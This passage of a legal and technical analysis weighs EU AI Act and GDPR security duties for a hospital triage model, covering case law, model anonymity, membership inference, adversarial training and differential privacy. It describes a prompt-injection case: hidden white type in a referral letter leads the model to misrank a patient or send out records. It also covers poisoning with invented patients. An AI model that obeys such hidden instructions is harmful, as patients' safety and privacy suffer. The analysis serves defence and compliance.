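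Article 15 of the AI Act also covers attacks that harm people without accessing or altering any data about them, such as manipulating a model so that it misjudges patients who arrive months later. The GDPR addresses such harm less directly, through its requirements that personal data be accurate and processed fairly.

Both laws measure risk by the harm to people. Beltrán distinguishes this from organisational risk, the harm to the organisation itself, and the two can differ widely. A leak of three overdose records may cost the hospital almost nothing, but one of those patients could lose a job over it. The theft of the model's parameters could ruin the company, but it matters under Article 32 only if someone can recover personal data from them. A company that copies its business risk register into an impact assessment will therefore rank some risks in the wrong order.

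Article 32 also differs from Article 15 in listing "the costs of implementation" among the factors to consider. An organisation can reasonably cite cost for not using 101 voting models, but not for leaving old accounts open, since closing them costs almost nothing.

### What a successful attack proves

The leading judgment on Article 32 is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21. The case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) calls it the first judgment to deal specifically with those requirements.

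In July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that attackers had broken into the computers of the National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred sued. One of them asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared that somebody might misuse her data to blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she hadn't proved that the agency's security was inadequate. On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice how to judge such cases.

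The Court held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that the security measures were inappropriate. Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk", which implies managing risk rather than eliminating it. The Court added that a duty to show that measures were appropriate would make no sense if every breach counted as a violation.

But the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate. The Court reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to show what went wrong inside someone else's computer system.

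National courts must assess the measures in two stages:

1. Identify the risks of a breach and the possible consequences for people, including how likely and how severe they are.
2. Decide whether the measures suit those risks, given the state of the art, the costs, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing.

Judges must assess what the controller actually did and how well it worked, not just what it intended. A hospital policy of screening every letter, for example, would carry little weight if someone had switched off the filter because it blocked too many scans. A court cannot simply adopt an expert's conclusion, and it may not need an expert report at all if, for instance, an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures.

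The agency also argued that it wasn't liable because criminals had carried out the attack. The Court rejected this as a general excuse. A controller escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage, for example because its own failings had no causal link to the harm. Fear of misuse can itself be damage that deserves compensation, according to *Cybercrime* (2023), a press release on the case from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

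The judgment concerned stolen tax data, but its reasoning fits AI well. Most defences against prompt injection sometimes fail, so a rule that treated every successful attack as proof of negligence would make language models almost unusable with personal data. However, if a hidden instruction makes the triage system send out patient records, the hospital must prove that its measures were appropriate, and the company probably holds the test results and design documents. Unless its contract gives it access to them, the hospital may lose a case it could have won.

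### When the model itself is personal data

The hospital's archive clearly contains personal data, but it is less obvious whether the triage model does, because the model consists of numbers and has no row for each patient. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it. The company can then store, copy or sell it without meeting the GDPR's requirements, and a thief who takes it has not taken personal data.

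Ireland's data protection authority put the question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects a single answer for all models. Some can never be anonymous because they exist to reproduce data about particular people, such as a model tuned to imitate one person's voice. Others may still have absorbed personal data in their parameters, though nobody intended it. Such a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data:

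- that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
- that someone could obtain the data through queries, on purpose or by accident.

The assessment must consider all means that the controller or another person is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include how unusual the training records are, who can access the model, what other information an attacker might have, how much time and money the attack would take, and what technology is available. Authorities may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can access.

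So a security property, resistance to extraction, decides whether the GDPR applies to the model. The standard for anonymity is also stricter than Article 32's standard for security. Suppose the company trains on 200,000 records and its testers recover three, or 0.0015 per cent. If only verified hospitals can query the system, the company might argue that its security is appropriate to the risk. But it could not call the model anonymous, because the likelihood of extraction is not insignificant for those three patients. They are likely to have rare conditions or unusual histories, and disclosure would harm them most.

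#### How a company could show anonymity

The EDPB suggests looking at the whole development process, including whether the company left out data it didn't need, replaced names, and used training methods that limit memorisation. One such method is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the trained model. An output filter that blocks patient names can make extraction through queries less likely, but it doesn't protect against someone who has the model's parameters and runs it without the filter.

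The EDPB treats passing tests against well-known attacks as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Its examples are membership inference, attribute inference (working out an unknown fact about a person), model inversion, reconstruction of the data, exfiltration, and regurgitation, where a model repeats its training data. The company should document the threat model and who tested the model, when, how and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from this evidence that the company took effective measures to anonymise the model, it may conclude that the company has failed in its duty of accountability.

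A model can also stop being anonymous, because the test for anonymity depends on the technology available at the time. If a new extraction attack appeared in 2028, a model that everyone had treated as anonymous could then count as personal data, and the company might have copies at dozens of hospitals with no impact assessment for any of them. It would be safer to protect the model as if it were personal data from the start.

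The hospital keeps most of its duties even if the model is truly anonymous. Training the model involved processing personal data, and so does triaging each new patient. If the company trained the model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier violation should not affect later use of the model. If the model still contains personal data, the hospital should check whether the company obtained those data lawfully before using the model. This check should be more thorough where the risks are greater.

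#### Personal for whom?

In September 2025 the Court of Justice returned to the definition of personal data in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks. The agency had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced the names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without the key. The Court held that such data are not personal for everyone in all circumstances. They remained personal for the agency, which had the key, but might not be for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The agency had to tell people who would receive their data even if Deloitte could not identify them, because that duty depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the data.

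The case arose under the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data as the GDPR does. It suggests that coded triage records could be personal data for the hospital but not for the company. In practice, it would be hard to establish that the records are not personal data for the company. For example, a record of a 97-year-old who arrived at 3:10 on New Year's morning with firework burns could identify the patient without a name, especially if the local paper covered the accident.

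The judgment's effect on models is less clear. In its opinion nine months earlier, the EDPB considered what the controller "or another person" could do, while the judgment puts more weight on the particular holder's position. A hospital that can only send queries might therefore hold no personal data in the model even if the company does. The two approaches probably lead to the same result for a model that anybody can download, because some people who download it will know how to attack it.

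#### Proposed amendments

The European Commission tried to add a similar idea to the GDPR in November 2025 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. That package is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has already postponed Article 15. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected, with the Supervisor saying the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

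The member states agreed with the critics on this point. Their position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the present definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. It also covers the legal grounds for using personal data to train AI, and would allow some use of sensitive data with safeguards. Rudl (2026) criticises the position in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* for weakening data protection and opening up personal data for AI training.

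None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must settle its position before it can negotiate with the Council. The campaign group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the Swedish business association Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament's talks have paused because its largest group, the European People's Party, is divided. For now, the company should plan on the current definition.

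### When is an attack on a model a personal data breach?

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, that data. If an incident meets this definition, the controller may have to notify the supervisory authority and the people concerned, under deadlines that a later section covers. No court seems to have applied the definition to an attack on an AI model, so some of what follows is uncertain.

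#### A poisoned training set

The dismissed employee who relabels old chest-pain cases as minor causes a personal data breach, because he has no right to use the account and he alters information about identifiable patients. It is a breach even if the company has not yet trained on the records, and even if he changed only a training copy and not the medical files. If codes replaced the patients' names, it would still be a breach for the hospital as long as the hospital has the key that links them to the names.

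Suppose he instead adds 300 invented patients with chest pain and low urgency. The model learns the same dangerous pattern, but no real person's data have changed. This is probably not a personal data breach unless he saw real records while he was logged in, which would be a breach for a different reason. Poisoned text that the language model's publisher collected from the web is probably not a personal data breach either, if it is about nobody in particular.

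In all these cases, the danger is to future patients, whose data nobody has touched. The definition covers some poisoning because of what happens to the old records, which has little to do with why poisoning is dangerous.

#### An extracted patient record

If an outsider sends queries until the model returns a real patient's record, the result is unauthorised disclosure. It should not help the company much that the outsider had a valid account and nobody broke in, because permission to use a triage system isn't permission to read its training data. The definition also includes accidental disclosure, so it could cover a case where a nurse asks an innocent question and the answer reveals a stranger's overdose. The company would find it hard to keep calling the model anonymous after such a disclosure.

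Membership inference can have the same effect without revealing any of the record. The insurer infers that its applicant once made an emergency visit, which is health data. An inference that is only 60 per cent likely to be right is a harder case. The EDPB accepts that personal data extracted from a model may be inaccurate, because the model works by statistical inference. But if a model generates a false claim that a real person overdosed, there may have been no stored fact to disclose, and the problem is better treated as one of accuracy.

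#### A misled classifier

The letter with white type is the most difficult of the three. Its hidden instruction makes the model assign the patient urgency level 1. That level is personal data and it is false, but the attack created it, and "alteration" more naturally means changing data that already exist. The narrower reading seems better here, because a wider one would turn every wrong answer to a dishonest input into a personal data breach, including the answer to a patient who exaggerates.

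If the instruction instead makes the system overwrite another patient's stored level or send the waiting list to an outside address, there is a clear breach, because the system has altered or disclosed existing data. Denying the model the ability to do either therefore also reduces the number of breaches the hospital might have to report.

When an attacker misleads an AI system into producing a wrong ranking, the result can violate the GDPR even if it isn't a data breach. The principle of accuracy applies, and Article 32's list of risks that controllers must consider is not exhaustive. Article 15 of the AI Act addresses this attack far more directly, since it explicitly covers adversarial examples and applies even if existing data is unaffected.

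### Measures that serve both laws

Many of the best measures help with both laws at once, which makes it wasteful to run the two compliance projects separately.

Limiting access to the training archive reduces the number of people who can read or falsify the records. The same applies to the model's parameters, which a thief might use to recover data or design better attacks.

Encrypted backups are of little use to a thief without the keys, and encrypted connections stop outsiders from reading or changing a letter on its way to the hospital. But the system has to decrypt the letter before the model reads it, so encryption doesn't stop an instruction that the sender wrote in it.

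The hospital pseudonymises its records by replacing names and patient numbers with codes and storing the key elsewhere. A model trained on the coded records has fewer names to reveal, and an insider will find it harder to locate a particular person's record to falsify. The doctors' free text needs separate treatment because it often contains names, employers and family details.

Article 5 of the GDPR already requires controllers to use no more personal data than they need. If a model receives six fields from a referral letter instead of all three pages, less data can leak and attackers have less room to hide instructions.

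Article 32 of the GDPR mentions restoring data after an incident. If training data is poisoned, a company can retrain its model from a verified backup of an earlier training set, as long as that backup isn't poisoned too.

*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* describes decoys, fake servers that draw attackers away from real ones. The hospital could set up a database of invented patients that no employee has any reason to open. Anyone who opened it would attract attention, and no real patient's privacy would be at risk.

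Other measures improve security at the expense of privacy, or the reverse. Detailed logs are the clearest example, and a later section covers how long a hospital may keep them.

### Can a system be too insecure to use lawfully?

*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of Almada's course *Law & Compliance in AI Security & Data Protection* (2024), advises giving up AI where the risk stays too high, partly on the legal ground that deployment without a minimum level of cybersecurity may be unlawful. The GDPR does not state this rule explicitly. The EDPB commissioned the course, but published it under a disclaimer that the views are the author's and not necessarily the EDPB's.

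A hospital could use the Bulgarian judgment to argue against it. The Court said that the GDPR is not meant to eliminate the risk of breaches, and Article 32 takes the state of the art and costs into account. If nobody knows how to stop prompt injection completely, a hospital that uses the best available defences has arguably done all that the law requires.

This argument omits the second stage of the Court's test, under which the measures must be appropriate to the *risks*. Even the best available measures may be inadequate for a given risk. If an impact assessment shows a high risk that the controller cannot sufficiently reduce, Article 36 of the GDPR requires the controller to consult the data protection authority before processing begins, and the authority can prohibit the processing. Almada's view is therefore sound, and it matches the stricter reading of residual risk under the AI Act.

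How much security risk is acceptable depends partly on the alternatives. If nurses with a points table rank patients almost as well as the model, the hospital has little reason to expose 200,000 records to a model that leaks. A somewhat higher risk to the data may be proportionate if the model finds many strokes that the nurses miss. The hospital may also be able to give up only the part it cannot secure, for example by letting the model rank patients from the nurse's measurements and leaving the doctors' letters to the nurses.

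## Does hardening a model expose the people in its training data?

Article 15 of the AI Act lists adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks, so the triage company has to resist both, but the two duties can conflict. Suppose the company uses adversarial training so that small changes to an image no longer mislead its X-ray model. In several experiments, models hardened this way revealed more about whose data they were trained on. The patients in the archive would then lose some privacy to make the model's answers safer for later patients.

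### How membership inference works

A model usually makes predictions with higher confidence on examples it was trained on than on new ones, and the simplest attack relies only on this difference. The insurer in the earlier example would guess "member" if the model's confidence in its prediction for the applicant's file were above a threshold, such as 95 per cent.

The leading attack, LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), uses a separate standard for each record, because some records are easy for any model to predict. The attacker trains many models on similar data, half of them with the applicant's record and half without. They then check which half's certainty about the record is closer to the real model's.

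Two rates describe how well an attack works. The true positive rate is the share of members that it correctly identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. The difference is the attacker's advantage:

advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

Random guessing has an advantage of 0 points, and a perfect attack has 100. If half the tested records are members, the advantage is twice the amount by which accuracy exceeds 50 per cent, so an accuracy of 60 per cent means an advantage of 20 points.

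An attack's average accuracy can hide a serious leak. *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that identifies 0.1 per cent of members with certainty and guesses the rest. Its overall accuracy is only 50.05 per cent, but those few people have no protection. Researchers therefore often report how many members an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few non-members, for example 0.1 per cent.

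The insurer's conclusions also depend on how common members are among its applicants. Suppose an attack finds 10 per cent of members at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. If 100 of the insurer's 10,000 applicants are in the archive, the attack flags about ten of them and about ten other people, so about half the flags are wrong. If 5,000 applicants are in the archive, it flags about 500 members and five others. These flags are reliable, but the insurer could already have guessed that any applicant had a fair chance of being a former patient.

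### How much do current models leak?

Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier tests made the attack look too strong. Many of the models in those tests were badly overfitted, meaning they had learned peculiarities of their training examples that don't hold for new ones. The researchers gave the attacker 256 models for comparison and attacked image classifiers trained in three ways on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

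| Training | Accuracy on new images | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original LiRA tests | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| With more measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| The same, starting from a model trained on other images | 97.0% | 0.5% |

The extra measures are routine, such as training on rotated or recoloured copies of each image. They did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but when used alone they reduced it by one or two percentage points on two other datasets. An attacker also has to choose the threshold without seeing how the target model behaves on its own training data. With that restriction, and with members of the training data making up 1 per cent of the people tested, about a third of the people the strongest attack identified as members of the second model's training data were not members, on average.

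The best evidence for language models comes from *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters each to run LiRA properly. They measured success by the probability that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. For models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through the data, this probability stayed below 0.7 at every size.

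The attack was much more effective when the model had seen its training data repeatedly. Against a model with 140 million parameters, it scored 0.57 after one pass through the data and 0.80 after ten. The triage company would probably fine-tune a published language model with several passes through a fairly small archive, so the hospital's patients may be easier to detect than the people whose web pages the publisher used. But the attack needs many comparison models of similar size to the target, and few attackers could afford to train them for a large commercial model.

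#### Memorisation

A language model can also memorise a passage and repeat it, which reveals the passage's contents as well as its presence in the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) prompted open models with the beginnings of texts from their training data. The models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in about 1 to 2 per cent of attempts. One of them, Comma, did so in 0.9 per cent of attempts for passages that occurred once in training and 48.5 per cent for those that occurred at least ten times. The 48.5 per cent figure is based on only 26 passages, and the increase for another model, OLMo 3, was much smaller, from 0.2 to 2.8 per cent.

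In a hospital archive, the most common passages are standard phrases, which are harmless if exposed. But doctors also copy a patient's history from one letter into the next, so a chronically ill patient's history might appear thirty times. Removing these duplicates before training takes little effort and should protect the patients with the longest records.

Membership inference and memorisation need separate tests. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 of which were, and could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. A company that tests only whether a model repeats its training text could therefore miss a model that reveals who was a patient.

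Tests can overstate or understate how much a model has memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found that the model OLMo 2 32B completed 10-token endings from texts outside its training data about 24 per cent as often as endings from its training texts. Short matches partly reflect how predictable language is, so testers should compare the results with those for similar texts from outside the training data. Conversely, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) notes that extraction generally finds less than the model has memorised. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports estimates that language models memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training sequences.

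### What adversarial training adds

The claim that hardening a model endangers privacy comes mainly from Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. They tested three forms of adversarial training and three provable defences, which train the model to minimise a calculated upper limit on its worst-case error. The table compares the attacker's advantage against an ordinary model with the highest advantage against any hardened one.

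| Dataset | Ordinary model | Most exposed hardened model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face (photographs of 38 people) | 11.70 points | 52.10 points (provable defence) | 4.5 times |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 14.24 points | 28.98 points (adversarial training) | 2 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.86 points | 51.34 points (adversarial training) | 3.5 times |

A robust model should give the same answer after any small change to any image, but training can enforce this only around the images in the training set. Each of those images therefore influences the model more than it would in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model classified 96 per cent of altered training images correctly but only 47 per cent of altered new ones. An attacker can use this difference to infer whether an image was in the training set, by altering it and checking whether the model's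 confidence drops sharply.

Two further experiments on CIFAR-10 support this explanation. In the first, the researchers trained models to resist larger changes, and the advantage rose from 33 points at 2 brightness steps to 45 at 4 and 51 at 8. In the second, when they removed individual images and retrained, the hardened model's certainty about the missing images changed more than the ordinary model's.

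#### A provable defence that leaked less

The result does not hold for every hardened model. On Fashion-MNIST, the three provable defences did not increase the advantage. The same three researchers also found no increase on CIFAR-10 in *Membership Inference Attacks against Adversarially Robust Deep Learning Models*, where they attacked a small model with and without a provable defence.

| | Ordinary | Provable defence |
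|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 92.80% | 68.57% |
| Accuracy on new images | 85.15% | 66.33% |
| Accuracy on altered new images | 12.63% | 58.43% |
| Accuracy of membership inference | 54.37% | 51.11% |
| True positive rate | 86.00% | 72.00% |

Half the tested images were members, so the attack's advantage against the ordinary model was 2 × (54.37 − 50), or 8.7 points. Its true positive rate of 86 per cent therefore implies a false positive rate of about 77.3 per cent, so it also labelled most non-members as members. With the defence, the advantage fell to 2 × (51.11 − 50), or 2.2 points.

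The gap between accuracy on training images and on new images shrank in almost the same way, from 7.7 points to 2.2. This is expected because an attacker who guesses that every correctly classified image was in the training data has an advantage equal to this gap. The defended model revealed little about its training images because it had not learned them well. Its accuracy on new images also fell by almost 19 points, a loss that no gain in privacy or robustness could justify in triage.

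### Is the conflict unavoidable?

Hayes, who later co-wrote the study of language models, proved in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning* (2020) that robust training can raise or lower the risk of membership inference in a simple setting. The data are two classes of points, one centred on +μ and the other on −μ in every dimension, with a spread of σ. The proof compares the loss gap, which is the difference between a model's average error on new examples and on training examples, with and without robust training. A larger gap generally makes membership inference easier.

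Let n be the number of training examples and ε the size of the changes used in adversarial training. Dividing Hayes's formula for the robust model's gap by the one for the standard model gives:

robust gap ÷ standard gap = e^(−n(ε² + 2εμ)/2σ²) + e^(−n(ε² − 2εμ)/2σ²) − 1

With μ and σ both 1 and four training examples, training against changes of size 0.5 makes the gap about 3.6 times as large, while training against changes of size 2 almost eliminates it. If the size of the changes, ε, is smaller than μ, robust training increases the gap once the training set exceeds a certain size (two examples in the case above). If ε equals 2μ, robust training always reduces the gap.

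The favourable case is less useful than it seems, because the centres of the two classes are 2μ apart in each dimension, and a change of that size can turn a typical member of one class into a typical member of the other. In triage, this would be like requiring the model to give the same answer for a broken wrist and a healthy one. Hayes accepts that "adversarial example" is the wrong term here, though the simple model still classified ordinary examples perfectly.

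Hayes also tested photographs, with changes too small to alter what they showed. With 200 to 500 training images from CIFAR-10, the robust models resisted membership inference better than standard ones. As the training sets grew, the risk fell for both, but faster for standard models, so the robust ones ended up more exposed. If a company has a large archive, its patients are safer than they would be with a small one, but hardening the model still removes some of that safety.

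#### The memorisation study

Li and colleagues suspected that the attacks used in 2019 had given misleading results, because they tended to miss the unusual records that a model memorises most. They repeated the comparison with LiRA and four kinds of adversarial training. These are their averages for CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
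|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.8% | 0% | 8.2% |
| Basic adversarial training | 82.2% | 38.8% | 23.8% |
| TRADES | 80.0% | 45.2% | 17.9% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 45.9% | 10.6% |
| TRADES-AWP | 80.5% | 48.8% | 12.4% |

The abstract states that there is "not necessarily a trade-off" between robustness and privacy, which is true among the four hardened models. AWP, which also disturbs the model's parameters during training, resisted more attacks than the basic method and exposed less than half as many members. It may have exposed fewer because it fitted its training images less closely.

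But all four hardened models leaked more than the standard one, although the difference for AWP on CIFAR-10 was small enough to be chance. All four also leaked more on both of the other image datasets in the study. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the basic method raised the share of members found from 34 per cent to 69 per cent. The study confirms the 2019 finding with a better attack and shows that a careful choice of method can avoid much of the extra leakage.

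#### Later findings

Newer research has mostly refined this account. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) also attributes the extra exposure to overfitting, which adversarial training tends to make worse. If that is right, ordinary remedies for overfitting, such as stopping training earlier, should help. Jebreel and Sánchez's results make this plausible, but they did not test adversarially trained models.

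Other kinds of leak seem to increase more directly with robustness. *Class Attribute Inference Attacks* (2023) found that robust face recognition models revealed more about sensitive attributes of the people they recognised, even though the models were less accurate. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) tested attacks that used full access to face recognition models to try to reconstruct recognisable faces. The attacks generally worked better on more robust models. Some privacy defences had seemed to be exceptions, but attacks adapted to them recovered much more. A likely explanation is that robust models rely on features that people can see, such as the shape of a face, and an attacker needs those same features to reconstruct the face.

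These attacks measure something different from membership inference, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes the 2019 result as a broad trade-off that also holds for provable defences. The CIFAR-10 example above contradicts that, but only because the defended model was so inaccurate.

### Differential privacy

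Differential privacy addresses the cause of the leak by limiting how much a model can depend on any one person. Let M be a training process that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra person's record. M is differentially private if the following holds for every set S of possible trained models, whichever dataset is D:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

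P is probability. Here ε is the "privacy budget", not the size of a change to an image. When ε is small, the process produces almost the same range of models with or without the person's data. δ is a tiny allowance for failure, which the calculations below leave out.

To keep a rare record from leaving a clear mark on the model, the training software limits how strongly each example can adjust the model in one step, then adds random noise to the combined adjustment. The noise hides the limited effect the record still has.

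#### The cap on membership inference

The definition limits every membership inference attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Let T be the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. The attacker says "member" with probability T if the record was in the data and F if it wasn't, so T ≤ e^ε × F. The same reasoning for the answer "non-member" gives 1 − F ≤ e^ε × (1 − T). Adding the two and rearranging gives the cap:

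T − F ≤ (e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1)

| ε | Highest possible advantage | Most members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2 points | 0.27% |
| 2 | 76.2 points | 0.74% |
| 8 | 99.9 points | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, the last column is more reassuring than the 46-point advantage, which still looks high. An insurer that wants to be nearly sure about an applicant could identify at most about 1 member in 370. At ε = 8, the formula rules out almost nothing. A model trained with that budget may still resist every known attack, but only tests can provide evidence of that.

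#### The cap on poisoning

Differential privacy with parameter ε limits the influence of every record, including poisoned ones. If an attacker adds k false records, the probability of any given outcome can rise by a factor of at most e^(kε).

Suppose the company trains with ε = 1, and training on clean records has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing a model that ranks a certain kind of chest pain too low. An attacker then adds records of invented patients to the archive.

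| Invented patients | Highest possible probability of the dangerous model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 14.8% |
| 7 | No limit |

With seven false records the formula gives more than 100 per cent, so it guarantees nothing. At ε = 8, a single false record is enough to do this. In the earlier example, the vote among 101 separately trained models gave a guarantee against up to 19 false records, and Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents for their backdoor. Differential privacy is therefore useful against an insider who slips in one or two records, but a company shouldn't count on it against an organised attack.

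The same arithmetic applies to people who appear in the data more than once. If each emergency visit counts as a separate record and ε is 1, a patient with eight visits has a guarantee of only ε = 8, which is almost no protection. The hospital should ask what the guarantee covers and insist that it cover all of a patient's records together.

#### What it costs in accuracy

Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, illustrates the trade-off in using differential privacy throughout training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* a guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some text. They also compared its scores with those of two models trained without differential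 privacy.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

VaultGemma performs about as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, which benefited from a newer training method. The guarantee is narrower than "ε = 2" suggests, because it applies to each copy of a document separately, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times.

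Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that such models tend to state false facts instead of indicating that they lack the information. They fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, then prompted it to write articles on the same subjects. For articles about AI, 37.7 per cent of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent after differentially private fine-tuning with ε = 16, and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. The original model, which had not been trained on the new articles, scored 32.9 per cent, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 produced no measurable improvement in accuracy.

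The drop was smaller for science articles, from 56.1 to about 53.5 per cent. Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the private model's AI articles. The private models often scored better on a common measure of quality, how well a model predicts text, so a company that relied on that measure would miss the problem. The triage company would have to check directly whether its model invents allergies or diagnoses.

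The company can limit the damage by using differential privacy only when it fine-tunes a published model on the hospital's records. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably disturb what the model had already learned. As Sinha and colleagues warn, this leaves the publisher's original training data unprotected, but the hospital's patients would still have their guarantee. The model would learn common patterns from the records but little from rare cases, and it may lose accuracy mainly for small groups of patients.

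Differential privacy also does not make a model robust against altered inputs, so a company that needs both privacy and robustness has to test for both. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites some earlier studies which found that private training can make models easier to mislead, and another which showed that private models can also be robust.

### When is the conflict real?

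The conflict is most serious when a company uses adversarial training on patients' records, the model fits those records closely, and outsiders can see its confidence scores. The X-ray model could easily meet all three conditions. If the rates Li and colleagues found for CIFAR-10 applied to an archive of 200,000 patients, basic adversarial training would raise the number of patients an attacker could identify from about 16,000 to about 48,000. The rates for real X-rays may be quite different, so the company should run the same attack on its model before and after hardening it. The hospital can then report the difference in results in its data protection impact assessment.

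The company can reduce the exposure before giving up either aim. It can start from a model trained on public images, stop training before the model overfits, use a method such as AWP instead of the basic one, and show the model's certainty only to verified hospital staff. If members are still easy to identify, differential privacy with a small ε would provide a guarantee, but it would probably reduce accuracy more than an emergency department can accept.

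Most of the other defences do not create this conflict. Hashes on the training records, the fixed blood-pressure rule and a design that prevents the model from changing other patients' rankings all leave the model's training unchanged, so they cannot make it reveal more about the archive. Teaching a language model to ignore hidden instructions does change its training, but the company can use invented letters to do it.

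Whether adversarial training is worth the privacy risk depends on the threat model. To mislead the X-ray model, an attacker has to alter an image between the scanner and the screen, and someone who can do that inside a hospital network can probably do worse things more easily. If all the images come from the hospital's own scanners, securing the connection protects future patients without exposing the people in the model's training data. The case for adversarial training is much stronger if the system accepts images that patients upload from home, because the company has no control over what happens to those images on the way.

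## How much recording of users can security justify?

Several defences, such as query limits and tools that detect model copying, work only if someone records how people use the system. In the triage example, almost any record useful to a defender also reveals something about a patient's illness or a nurse's work.

### Why defenders want records, and why attackers do too

Repeated probing can be detected only by comparing queries. An insurer that wants to know whether an applicant's file was in the training data might submit it forty times in a week with small changes. Each query would look normal on its own, but so many nearly identical patient files in a week would be unusual.

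Records also help investigators reconstruct an attack. Suppose a nurse reports that the system ranked a sprained wrist above a suspected stroke. To run the case again and find the white type, the security team needs the original letter and needs to know which version of the model read it.

Poisoned data takes the longest to trace. The company may not notice the dismissed employee's false labels until the next model has misranked chest pain for months. To trace them, it needs to know which records it trained the model on, who last changed each one, and when.

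Attackers want the same records, because a week of triage entries shows who came in after an overdose or an assault. Cormack (2016), writing about incident response teams, points out that misuse of the teams' data can harm both users' privacy and system security. For example, a list of blocked letters would show an attacker which wordings to avoid. He concludes that these teams must make sure the benefit of their work exceeds the risk.

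Copies of user data are especially dangerous when they are forgotten. In *Digi* (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Hungarian telecommunications company that had copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a test database after a server fault. The company forgot to delete the copy, and about a year and a half later an ethical hacker got into it. The Court accepted that fixing errors could be compatible with the company's original purpose for collecting the data. But it found that keeping the copy after the repair broke the GDPR's limit on how long personal data may be stored.

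### The AI Act's minimum and the GDPR's limits

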